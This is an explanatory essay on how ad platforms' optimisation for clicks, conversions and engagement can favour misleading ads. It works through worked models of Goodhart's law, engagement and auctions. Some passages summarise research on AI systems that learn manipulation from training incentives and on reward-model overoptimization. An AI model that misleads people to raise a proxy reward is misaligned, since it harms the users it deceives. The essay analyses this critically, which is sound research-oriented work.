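# How optimising ads for clicks, conversions and engagement can produce manipulation

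## What ads are optimised for, and how manipulation can happen without intent

Online advertisers pay to show messages to people on websites, in apps, in search results and, more recently, in chatbots. Software runs most of this advertising. An advertiser names a result, such as a purchase, and a platform's software optimises for it by choosing who sees the ad, when, and often in which wording, to get as many of those results as the budget allows. Manipulation is influence that works by creating false beliefs or exploiting weaknesses in judgement, instead of by giving reasons or useful information. Software that optimises only for sales counts a misled buyer's purchase the same as a well-informed buyer's. If misleading ads sell more, the software can end up favouring them, even if nobody who built or used it meant to mislead anyone.

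### From a chosen goal to a recorded purchase

In this invented example, a company sells a sleep supplement by monthly subscription. The company is the advertiser, and it pays a platform, such as Google or Meta, whose software places ads. The publisher owns the site or app that the person came to use, such as a newspaper's website or a weather app, and the ad appears there. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta is both the platform and the publisher.

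The advertiser first chooses an optimisation goal, the event it wants the platform to maximise. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers who buy ads through Meta's software, lists options including link clicks, results on the advertiser's own site, and "post engagement". Post engagement covers most things a person can do with an ad, from clicking and liking to watching a video for a certain time. The goal determines who sees the ad, so if the advertiser picks app installs, the ad goes to people who are more likely to install the app. To find them, the platform estimates each person's predicted action rate, the chance that they will take the chosen action after seeing a given ad, and combines it with the advertiser's bid in an auction. Ad delivery is the automated choice of who sees the ad, within the audience the advertiser permits.

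Suppose the platform shows the supplement ad 10,000 times. Each showing to one person is an impression. A hundred people click, so the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) is 1%. The click takes them to the company's own site, where the platform normally can't track them, so the company adds tracking code from the platform to its pages. Many people call this code a pixel. When a visitor reaches the order-confirmation page, the code reports the order to the platform. Five people subscribe. Each subscription is a conversion, the action an advertiser wants and records, and an attribution rule determines which ad gets the credit. The platform can then train its models on data from those five people to find others like them. If the campaign cost $100, the company paid $10 per thousand impressions, $1 per click and $20 per subscriber.

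Tracking also shapes what people see before they click anything. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (Boerman, Kruikemeier and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2017), a review of research up to September 2016, describes an advertising network that serves thousands of sites and follows people across them, often with cookies, small files that let a company recognise a browser. Someone who has been reading about cars sees car ads, while someone else on the same page at the same time sees ads for furniture.

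The main measure of online advertising moved roughly from impressions to clicks to conversions. Early web banners copied print, and advertisers paid per thousand impressions. An impression means only that the ad loaded, perhaps at the bottom of a page where nobody scrolled, so the advertiser took all the risk that people would ignore it. Payment per click, which search engines made common around 2000, moved much of that risk to the seller of the space, but an accidental tap still costs the advertiser as much as a click from a serious customer. Once tracking code could report sales, advertisers could ask for sales. Advertisers ultimately want profit they would not otherwise have made, and conversions are the closest of the three measures to that, followed by clicks and then impressions.

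The way advertisers pay has changed less than this history suggests. In one of Meta's examples, an advertiser willing to spend $10 per app install sets installs as the optimisation goal and impressions as the billing event. The advertiser pays each time the ad is shown, and the software looks for the impressions most likely to lead to an install.

Each step in this sequence brought the count closer to what the advertiser wants, but none recorded whether the buyer was glad. A subscriber who thought she was buying a single bottle counts as one conversion, the same as a subscriber who read the terms and wanted a monthly supply. Clicks and conversions are proxy metrics, measurable quantities that people use in place of what they care about. They are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

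### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. They disagree about what makes something manipulation, which matters for advertising because some accounts require an intent to manipulate.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it defeats assumptions that are usually reliable. In the paper's example, smokers can guess roughly why a health ministry puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, so the influence isn't hidden. If the public learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print those pictures to drive smokers to drink, it would rightly feel manipulated. On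 this account, exploiting a weakness and targeting an individual are ways of imposing a hidden influence, but only the hiding is strictly necessary for manipulation. Behavioural targeting is often hidden in practice, even where the industry labels it. Boerman and colleagues cite a study in which only a quarter of respondents remembered the icon that discloses it.

Hiddenness doesn't describe nagging or guilt trips well, though, because the target can usually see what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses two other kinds of account, which treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure. The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account is of the first kind. It holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation, and that a manipulator tries to make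 someone fall short of these ideals. A false "only two left" message creates a false belief, while an ad that frightens a healthy person about ordinary tiredness creates an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 also covers pressure, on the ground that people who give in to it make a mistake by choosing against their own better judgement. For example, a tired reader might subscribe at the sixth reminder despite knowing it is a bad idea. It is not settled whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

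Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons they have for doing it. Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden, and gives an example from advertising. Zaire, an expert in online targeting, approaches her thirtieth birthday and sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows what the marketers are doing and tries to ignore it, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks she has clearly encountered manipulation, and that nothing was hidden from her. He adds that if manipulation had to stay hidden, whether it took place would depend on the victim's alertness, and the natural policy response would be to educate the public and leave the manipulators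 alone.

Susser and his co-authors respond to cases like Zaire's by arguing that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it and resist it, so if she gives way she has simply acted on bad reasons. This argument seems too simple for advertising. People can know that ads are targeted without knowing which of their weaknesses a particular ad was chosen to suit, and they can see an influence clearly and still be swayed by it.

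Accounts of manipulation differ on what the manipulator must intend. Susser and colleagues say that the hiding must be intended. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's earlier account as defining manipulative acts by an agent's intentional influence on someone's attitudes. Klenk requires an aim to influence but not an aim to hide or deceive. An advertiser who wants subscriptions and lets software run whatever brings them in comes very close to meeting Klenk's conditions.

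An advertiser that runs an accurate ad only because it sells, and would have run it even if it were inaccurate, may also meet Klenk's conditions for manipulation. Klenk can accept this, since on his view manipulation is not wrong by definition (parents often manipulate small children). But it makes carelessness an imprecise way to identify the ads that do damage. Noggle's focus on what goes wrong in the person's judgement is more useful for that, and one can adopt it without deciding whether manipulation requires intent.

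### When the influencer is software

These definitions were written mainly with human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what would count as manipulation by a system whose designers did not intend any. They exclude cases where people use AI to manipulate others, and divide the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

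A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. If a causal diagram has a path from the system's choice of ad, through the reader's beliefs, to a click that the system is rewarded for, then the system has an incentive to affect those beliefs. The diagram does not show whether the system will do so, since it may have too little data or may learn another way of getting clicks. A system without this incentive could also, in principle, manipulate readers by chance if it acted at random. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, which makes incentives the obvious thing to change.

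In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. This doesn't imply consciousness or blame. The definition separates a steady pattern from an accident, such as when software tries fifty headlines at random and shows a deceptive one for an hour. One proposed test is to change how the world responds and watch whether the system adapts. If a scare headline stopped producing clicks and the software dropped it, that would suggest the software had been using the headline because of the clicks. There is no agreed measure or threshold for this kind of intent.

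Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. But they find it hard to say whether people would have to be unaware that the system exists, how it was trained, or how it reached a particular decision. Asking people whether they are aware of these things is also unreliable, because they may be wrong about the system and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

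Harm raises a different difficulty. One definition holds that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Applying this to an ad means comparing the buyer with the same buyer in a world where the ad never appeared. Someone has to decide what that world contains, which could be no ads at all, a random ad or a competitor's ad. They also have to decide which changes in a person count as harmful, which is a question of values. Some influence that bypasses deliberation seems beneficial, as when a country makes organ donation the default and registrations rise.

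One objection is that there can be no manipulation without a manipulator. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) gives a careful version of this objection. Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude, and Graff looks for one in the company, the people inside it and the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, the people may each truthfully say that they never intended the outcome, and ascribing intentions to an algorithm is even more controversial. But dropping the requirement altogether could make innocent influence count as manipulation. Suppose Alice feels insecure after an evening of looking at photographs of her friends at parties, and a friend who doesn't know this invites her to a concert. She may decide badly if she goes, but the friend has not manipulated her.

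Graff reports a reply by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, who look at what explains the influence. The friend would have sent the same message whatever Alice's mood. Suppose instead that Alice gets an ad for concert tickets because the software has learned that people like her click on such ads after seeing such photographs. She is shown the ad because of its effect on people in her state. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* defends a similar concept of manipulation, which doesn't require intention and so allows the algorithm itself to be the manipulator. Graff thinks the proposal moves in the right direction but doubts that anyone can reliably explain the outputs of a large neural network. For advertising, this doubt is only half right, because it is usually clear that an ad was chosen partly because the software predicted a response, though often unclear whether the response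 came from interest or confusion.

Graff ends up neutral about the word "manipulation" and asks whether the company predictably put people's autonomy at risk when it could have refrained. That seems the right lesson. The word can describe how an influence works on a person, and who intended, expected or tolerated it is a separate question.

### Four cases of intent

Manipulation is intended when someone chooses an influence because it misleads or exploits. The best-known advertising example is disputed. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Susser and colleagues call the practice described in the document undoubtedly manipulative, but whether Facebook engaged in it remains in question. Facebook said the report was misleading and that the features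 were not for targeting ads.

Manipulation is unforeseen when nobody involved expected it. Alice's concert ad could be an example. An engineer set the software to find clicks, a ticket seller paid for them, and the link between party photographs, insecurity and ticket sales existed only as a pattern in the model. Calling manipulation unforeseen doesn't settle whether people should have expected it. Graff points out that harm can be foreseeable for a company as a whole even when no individual in it could have foreseen it.

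Manipulation is foreseen when someone doesn't want it but expects it as a likely side effect and goes ahead anyway. Suppose the supplement company runs an A/B test, showing two versions of an ad to randomly chosen groups and keeping the one that scores higher. The marketing manager knows from past tests that alarming headlines tend to win. She would prefer a calm one, but she starts the test with no check on accuracy and uses whichever ad wins.

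Manipulation is known but tolerated when someone has evidence that it is already happening and lets it continue. Three months later, the refund requests show that many subscribers thought they were buying one bottle. The manager reads them, sees that the ad is still meeting its target for cost per subscriber, and leaves it running. She now has much less room to say that she might have been wrong than in the previous case, when she had only an expectation.

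The boundaries between these four are not always sharp. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said its makers knew they were building something to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology", which sounds like intention. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* cautions that even here the connection between what Parker or the company intended and the influence on any one user is tenuous. With a single ad, the advertiser may intend a deception that the platform tolerates and the publisher knows nothing about. Courts and regulators also have their own tests for intent and knowledge, which do not exactly match these four.

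### Dishonest advertisers and honest systems

A misleading ad can reach a large audience in two ways that are easily confused. In one, the advertiser lies. For example, a supplement company says that a clinical trial proved its product works when no such trial exists, and the platform distributes the ad. The ad was deceptive before any optimisation began, so finding and removing the advertiser would solve the problem.

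In the other, nobody needs to lie. Suppose the company writes two headlines in good faith, "May help you fall asleep sooner" and "Wake up rested". Some readers take the second as a promise, and its click-through rate is 2%, against 1% for the first. If the platform splits 100,000 impressions evenly, the second headline gets 1,000 of the 1,500 clicks, or two-thirds. If the software instead gives nine-tenths of the impressions to the better performer, that headline gets 1,800 of 1,900 clicks, about 95%. The headlines haven't changed and the clicks were counted accurately, but the selection rule has moved most of the audience to the version that more people misunderstand. Removing a dishonest advertiser doesn't prevent this, because the same rule still chooses among the remaining ads.

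In real markets, selection and intent mix. Advertisers can see which ads do well and copy them, and a writer who notices that vague promises do well may eventually make false ones. So far, most of the evidence that selection alone favours bad material comes from the software that ranks ordinary posts. Carroll and colleagues observe that the spread of clickbait and angry content on social media is consistent with ranking systems learning that such features raise engagement, and that companies have had to deliberately demote this material. They think that how social networks spread content and what people choose to produce and read probably also explain part of the pattern.

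## Why maximising a proxy favours misleading ads

The example of the two sleep headlines assumed that the version more people misunderstood also drew more clicks. The more popular of two ads may just as well be the more useful one. A small statistical model shows when choosing the ad with the highest score tends to favour misleading ads, and when it tends to favour useful ones.

### Usefulness and misleading pull

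Suppose that an ad's measured response is p = u + b, and that the software can measure only p, not u or b separately. Usefulness, u, is the response from people who understand the offer and want it. Misleading pull, b, is the response from people who would have passed if they had understood it. Both are measured relative to the average ad, so a negative value means below average. Across all the ads an advertiser might run, u and b are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and standard deviations σu and σb.

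Someone who knows p can still estimate u. With normal distributions the best estimate is a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of u and p divided by the variance of p. Because b is independent of u, that covariance is simply σu². The variance of p is σu² + σb². The average usefulness of ads with score p, written E[u | p], and their average misleading pull are therefore:

E[u | p] = p · σu² / (σu² + σb²)

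E[b | p] = p · σb² / (σu² + σb²)

Each part's average share of the score is proportional to its variance. If σu = 1 and σb = 2, misleading pull has four times the variance of usefulness and makes up, on average, four-fifths of an above-average score. Scores then have a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above, which gives the first two rows below. The last two rows repeat the calculation for σb = 0.5.

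| Spread of misleading pull | Ads tested | Winner's p | Winner's u | Winner's b | u − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σb = 2 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | −2.1 |
| σb = 2 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | −3.4 |
| σb = 0.5 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| σb = 0.5 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

If each unit of b harms the person as much as a unit of u helps them, the last column is the winner's net value to that person. An ad picked at random has a net value of zero on average. With σb = 2, the winner from 10 ads has a net value below zero, and the winner from 100 is worse still, although it is more useful. This happens without anyone writing more deceptive ads, because the advertiser only draws more ads from the same pool and keeps the top one.

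With σb = 0.5, testing more ads leaves people better off. The result also reverses if misleading pull does little damage. If each unit of b does as much harm as losing h units of u, the winner's net value is p · (σu² − hσb²) / (σu² + σb²), so more testing helps people whenever hσb² is smaller than σu². With σb = 2, h must be below a quarter. h may well be that low for a reader who taps a vague headline, sees the mistake and leaves, having lost a few seconds. It is much higher for someone who ends up with a subscription that is hard to cancel.

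How strongly selection by clicks favours misleading ads depends on how much the ads differ in the clicks they gain by misleading people, not on the average across ads. If every ad for sleep supplements exaggerated equally, choosing among them by clicks would not favour exaggeration. This suggests that selecting by clicks could serve people well when software chooses which of many products to show someone, since most products are irrelevant to most people and usefulness therefore varies a great deal. The same rule could serve people badly when software chooses among fifty headlines for one supplement, because the product stays the same and much of what varies is how people understand the offer.

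In practice, an ad's score also depends on luck and on harmless attractions, such as a clearer photograph. These account for part of the winning ad's score, so they shrink both the gain in usefulness and the damage, but they don't change which is larger.

### Goodhart's law and extreme ads

The model is a simple case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the better-known wording, about measures that become targets, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

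*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The u + b model is an example of the regressional kind, in which the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so selecting high scores also selects for error. In the causal kind, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, an advertiser might notice that buyers spend longer on the order page and make the page slower to read, which would increase time on the page without increasing sales. In the adversarial kind, people with their own aims exploit the proxy, such as fraudsters who generate fake clicks because someone pays for clicks. In the extremal kind, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at very high scores.

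With normal distributions there is no such change, and the winning ad's usefulness keeps rising as the advertiser tests more ads. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained on proxy scores, derives the same result and concludes that the declines in its own experiments must have another source. In that research, the gap between proxy and goal is usually just error. In advertising, the gap can itself cost people money, so they can lose even while the ad's usefulness is still rising.

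The problem is worse when misleading pull has a heavier tail. An example is the mild case (σb = 0.5) with one change: one ad in a thousand, such as a fake news report of a miracle cure, has a misleading pull of 20. The winner's average usefulness then rises from 1.4 with 10 ads to 2.0 with 100, but falls to about 1.2 with 1,000. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one extreme ad, and if it does, an extreme ad wins however useless the product is. Across all batches of that size, the winner's average misleading pull is about 13.

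El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain the same rise and fall mathematically. In their model, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law, so enormous discrepancies are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. At extreme scores, the expected goal falls back to its value without selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar limit for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, as long as the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter. An ad selected for such an extreme score would be about as useful as one picked at random, and nearly all of its score would come from b.

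El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide to how selective it is safe to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are too pessimistic as a general rule. When the goal also has a power-law tail, selection becomes counterproductive only at much stricter cutoffs, and if the goal's tail is the heavier one, a very high score on the measure is strong evidence of a high value on the goal. A market with a few products that are enormously useful to the right people would be an example.

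It is hard to know which case describes advertising. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) plots engagement with individual stories on a working content platform but cannot determine whether the tails follow a power law or the somewhat lighter lognormal distribution. Even a clear answer would describe only total response, not u and b separately.

The uncertainty matters because standard business advice also depends on the tails. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises work by Azevedo and colleagues, which recommends testing many ideas on small samples, rather than a few thoroughly, if a few ideas are likely to be far better than the rest. This makes sense for a firm looking for a rare great product, but if the firm scores its ideas by clicks, it may end up searching very efficiently for the rare ad that promises a fake cure.

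The assumption that u and b are independent is also doubtful, since a company with a weak product has more reason to exaggerate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the two to be related. If c is the covariance of u and b, usefulness rises on average by (σu² + c) / (σu² + σb² + 2c) for each extra point of score. With σu = 1, σb = 2 and a correlation of −0.5, c is −1 and the rise is zero, so the winning ad is no more useful than the average one. A stronger negative correlation makes it less useful than average. When u varies more than b, usefulness still rises with the score whatever the correlation. In another of the paper's examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and its largest values occur with the lowest values of the goal, so maximising the measure pushes the goal to its minimum.

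### Wanting one more

People also respond to things they understand perfectly well and will regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their model splits a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and takes the forward-looking self's preferences as the real ones. (That is a judgement about values, and some people would side with the chips.) The person views items one after another. With probability m, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the person goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there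 is a probability q that it still wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once the forward-looking self has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the person there for another m/(1 − m) items on average, which bring no benefit. This gives:

Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

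If the net value would be negative, the forward-looking self stays away from the platform altogether. With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, the outcomes are:

| Pull on the impulsive self (m) | Items viewed | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises while welfare falls, until the person abruptly quits. The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it can't see their happiness, so it maximises the length of their visits. It can't detect the problem from session length, because sessions would also have lasted nine items if it had left m at zero and improved its content so that people wanted nine items instead of five. The net value would then have been 18 instead of 6.

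Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + m. People are then best off when m is about 0.55, with sessions of about six items and a net value of 11.5. A platform maximising engagement would raise m to about 0.94, where sessions last nearly 20 items and the net value is back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, it either has more impulsive appeal or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second when one short video would have been enough. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content has much impulsive appeal and all of it has roughly equal value.

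The model is about content feeds, but the same ambiguity applies to ads. A late-night impulse purchase and a considered purchase each count as one conversion, and both can happen without the buyer believing anything false.

### When better data helps people and when it harms them

A platform that knows more about people could use that knowledge to find them better products or products that fool them. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) model a platform that can do either and work out which is more profitable.

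The platform offers a user one of several products at a time. A product is good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the user learns which by using it. A bad product normally disappoints the user sooner or later, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning that they don't disappoint for a while. One of the paper's examples is a mobile game with beautiful graphics that lets new players win early on. The user knows that glossy products exist but not which products are glossy. In equilibrium, she pays a price equal to the probability she currently assigns to the product being good.

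Without data on how similar people behaved, the platform offers the product the user thinks most promising, and moves to the next when that one disappoints. With this data, it can tell which products will at first seem better to the user than they are. She doesn't realise the platform knows this, so she infers nothing about a product from the fact that the platform offers it.

Suppose a shopper thinks each of two products has a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy. A glossy product is a bad one that seems good at first. The platform knows that product A is glossy and product B isn't, so B has a two-thirds chance of being good. If A's gloss never fades, A never disappoints her, and the price she will pay for it climbs from 0.50 towards 0.67, although it is worth nothing. B might disappoint her at any time and end the sales, so the platform earns more from A. If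 A's gloss fades quickly, A will soon disappoint her, and the platform earns more by steering her to B.

The general theorems follow the same pattern. The platform's data raises its profits whether gloss fades fast or lasts. Users also benefit if gloss fades fast enough, but if it lasts long enough, both users and society as a whole are worse off. A wider range of products can make this worse, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy one. This happens when gloss lasts, users have little idea at the start which products are good, and the platform already has enough products to choose from.

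These results depend on the user being naive. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if she treated any departure from the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, there would be an equilibrium in which the platform couldn't use its data at all. The model also has only one platform, and it leaves open whether users would eventually learn. Even so, it makes a vague worry about data specific enough to investigate, because one can study how long a bad purchase of a given product keeps looking like a good one.

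### Competition without understanding

Legal scholars made a version of this argument before online advertising was a large business. In the debate over product liability, scholars disagreed about whether consumers overestimate or underestimate product risks, but both sides treated people's biases as fixed. Hanson and Kysar (1999) replied in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* that sellers influence which biases come into play, and gain from encouraging the ones that raise sales. So even if most biases make people too cautious, sellers will look for the others.

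In an experiment with microwave ovens, 43% of people chose a mid-priced Panasonic over a cheap Emerson. When the experimenters added an expensive Panasonic, 60% chose the mid-priced one. A shop that stocked the expensive model for some other reason would see the same shift in sales, and would probably keep stocking it.

Sellers can exploit consumers' biases without knowing any psychology. Hanson and Kysar argue that the market will evolve, "whether by design or not", until only firms that do so survive. The economist Milton Friedman had defended the assumption of rational behaviour by comparing people to an expert pool player, who plays as if he knew the physics. Hanson and Kysar apply the same reasoning to firms, arguing that those that survive behave as if they had studied the literature on bias. In one of their anecdotes, Campbell's Soup knew that shelving its cans out of alphabetical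 order raised sales by 6%. A company could use that figure without caring about the reason, which is that customers looking for tomato soup come across the clam chowder.

"Only firms" is too strong, since a seller can also survive by having low prices or good products, and Hanson and Kysar describe their own evidence as anecdotal and modest. But automated ad testing removes one obstacle to their mechanism, which is that competition between firms works slowly. A firm has to lose money or close before its methods disappear, whereas an ad test can drop a losing headline within a day, and the firm stays in business to test another fifty.

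### Repeat purchase, reputation and competition

The standard reply is that deception is bad for business, because customers who feel cheated don't come back, and they warn others. According to Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, this deters cheating only if the future profit a seller would lose, discounted to the present, exceeds what it would gain.

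Suppose an honest supplement company makes $3 a month from each customer for 20 months, or $60 in all, ignoring discounting. A rival that sells cheap filler makes $10 a month until the customer notices. If she notices after one month, the rival makes only $10, and honesty is much more profitable. If she takes eight months, the rival makes $80. In this example, deception is more profitable if it lasts longer than six months.

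Klein and Leffler conclude that prices usually have to be above the perfectly competitive level to keep sellers honest, because a seller that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing by cheating. The money a seller spends on advertising can then be a sign of good faith, since the seller recovers it only by staying in business. This reasoning applies better to a brand built over decades than to a $100 test campaign that the advertiser can abandon next week and restart under another name.

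There is good evidence that reputation works in some online markets. *Reputation and adverse selection* uses data on eBay sellers to estimate that removing the site's reputation system would raise the market share of low-quality sellers and cut consumer surplus (what buyers gain beyond the price they pay) by 35%. When eBay made its ratings less biased, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that buyers became more satisfied while sellers were no more likely to leave, which suggests that existing sellers had improved their behaviour. But when Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) sold goods on eBay under new seller names, they found that one or two negative ratings did not lower the prices they got.

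MacLeod concludes from a survey of economic work on contracts that how well repeat purchase disciplines sellers depends heavily on the good. It should work well for coffee, which people buy often and can judge as soon as they taste it. It should work badly for things people buy once or rarely, such as a mattress or a training course, and for sellers who can easily reappear under a new name. It is also weak where the cost is hidden or delayed, as with a free trial that turns into a subscription.

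The hardest cases are what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers can't check even after using them. An article on FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives therapeutic effect as an example. Someone who takes a supplement and sleeps better for a week can't easily tell whether the supplement helped, but may still buy it again and recommend it. Repeat sales and good reviews of such a product are therefore also proxies, and a misleading ad can raise both.

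Arbel (2020) points out in *Reputation Failure* that reputational information, such as reviews, is a public good. Everyone can use a review, but only the reviewer spends time writing it, so people have little reason to write as many as the market needs. The reviews that do appear may not represent what most buyers experienced.

Competition might still help if an honest firm could profit by exposing a deceptive rival. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) shows why this may not happen. In its model, firms charge a visible price, which can't fall below some floor, and an additional price that naive customers overlook unless a firm reveals it. If the product is worth its cost to society and there are enough competitors, the deception ends, because a firm that reveals the additional price can win customers who still want the product. If the product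 isn't worth that cost, informed customers stop buying it, so no firm selling it gains by telling them.

Sellers can still profit from leaving charges unexplained when a better product is available. Customers who understand the charges switch to that product, and the sellers they leave have even less reason to explain the charges to the rest, who would switch too if they understood. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* applies this argument to credit cards and mutual funds.

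Laboratory markets run for the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, support the same conclusion. The need to attract repeat buyers was not enough to make sellers build a reputation for good quality, but a requirement that advertising or labelling be truthful was. In the u + b model, such a requirement removes ads with a large b before selection begins, so the highest scorer is more likely to be a useful ad.

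## How ad auctions find the people most likely to respond

The model of usefulness and misleading pull gave each ad one score for its whole audience, but in an ad auction the same ad has a different score for each person who might see it. An ad that most people would ignore can still win auctions if the platform can find the few people likely to respond.

### One auction, step by step

An auction starts when an app has space to show someone an ad. Every advertiser whose permitted audience includes that person can compete. There are too many ads to examine them all closely, so the software first retrieves a shortlist and then ranks it. In an August 2026 engineering post, Meta said this involves processing thousands of ads within milliseconds.

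To work that fast, Meta does much of the computing beforehand. One model processes up to thousands of a person's past actions, such as views, clicks and purchases, and stores a numerical summary of them. The summary contains nothing about any particular ad. When an ad space comes up, a second, faster model combines the summary with the person's latest activity and each candidate ad to calculate the predicted action rate.

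The optimisation goal determines which action the model predicts. If an advertiser on Meta changes the goal from reaching many different people to getting app installs, the same ad can go to different people within the same permitted audience.

The platform then works out each ad's total value:

Total value = bid × predicted action rate + quality term

Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula in this form. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's own explanation, which lists the same three ingredients: the bid, the predicted action rate and the ad's quality. Multiplying the bid by the predicted action rate turns a price for a result into a value for one impression. The quality term adjusts for how good or relevant the platform thinks the ad is.

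The ad with the highest total value wins, so the highest bidder can lose. Many advertisers don't set a bid themselves. Pubcast with Jon Loomer (2025), a podcast for people who buy Meta ads, explains that Meta normally bids for them, within any limits they set. Platforms also sometimes depart from ranking by total value, for example to spread a budget over the day or to avoid showing someone the same advertiser twice in a row.

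Finally, the platform records what the person did and uses it as training data. Meta's main advertising model is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). According to a November 2025 Meta post, GEM trains continuously on new data and learns from how people interact with ordinary posts as well as ads.

### A shoe ad against a miracle supplement

Suppose two advertisers compete, and both let the platform show their ads to any adult. A shoe seller bids $20 per purchase, and the platform predicts that 0.1% of people who see the ad will buy. A miracle-supplement seller bids $40. The platform predicts a purchase rate of 0.02% for most people, but 0.4% for someone who has bought such pills before. If the quality terms are zero, the ads are worth:

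| Person | Shoe ad | Supplement ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | $20 × 0.1% = 2 cents | $40 × 0.02% = 0.8 cents | Shoes |
| Past buyer of such pills | $20 × 0.1% = 2 cents | $40 × 0.4% = 16 cents | Supplement |

The supplement ad loses nearly every auction but easily wins the one for the past buyer. The seller never asked to reach people who believe in miracle cures, and may not know that the platform can recognise them.

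Suppose that one person in a hundred is a past buyer. If the platform knew only the average response rate, it would predict about 0.024% for everyone. The supplement ad would be worth just under 1 cent per impression and would lose every auction, including the ones for past buyers. In this example, the ad can compete only because the platform predicts each person's response separately.

A small quality penalty would not change this result. The shoe ad would win the auction for the past buyer only if the supplement's penalty were more than 14 cents, which is seven times the shoe ad's entire value.

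The past buyer's response then feeds into the next prediction. Suppose the platform estimates the rate for past buyers by dividing purchases by impressions, and has seen 4 purchases in 1,000 impressions. If she buys, the estimate rises to 5 in 1,001, or about 0.5%, and the ad is worth 20 cents instead of 16. If she doesn't, it falls only from 0.4% to 0.3996%. Over many impressions the rises and falls balance out, so an accurate estimate doesn't keep climbing. But if she buys, her own record permanently shows at least two purchases of such pills, and every other seller of similar pills benefits because the model uses that record to predict her response to their ads.

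The platform also corrects overestimates of a group's response more easily than underestimates. If it overestimates the response, the ad wins auctions for that group, few people buy, and the platform lowers its estimate. An underestimate can persist because the ad loses those auctions and hardly anyone in the group sees it. Unless the platform deliberately experiments, the ad tends to keep going to the kind of people who responded early.

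### How much prediction has improved

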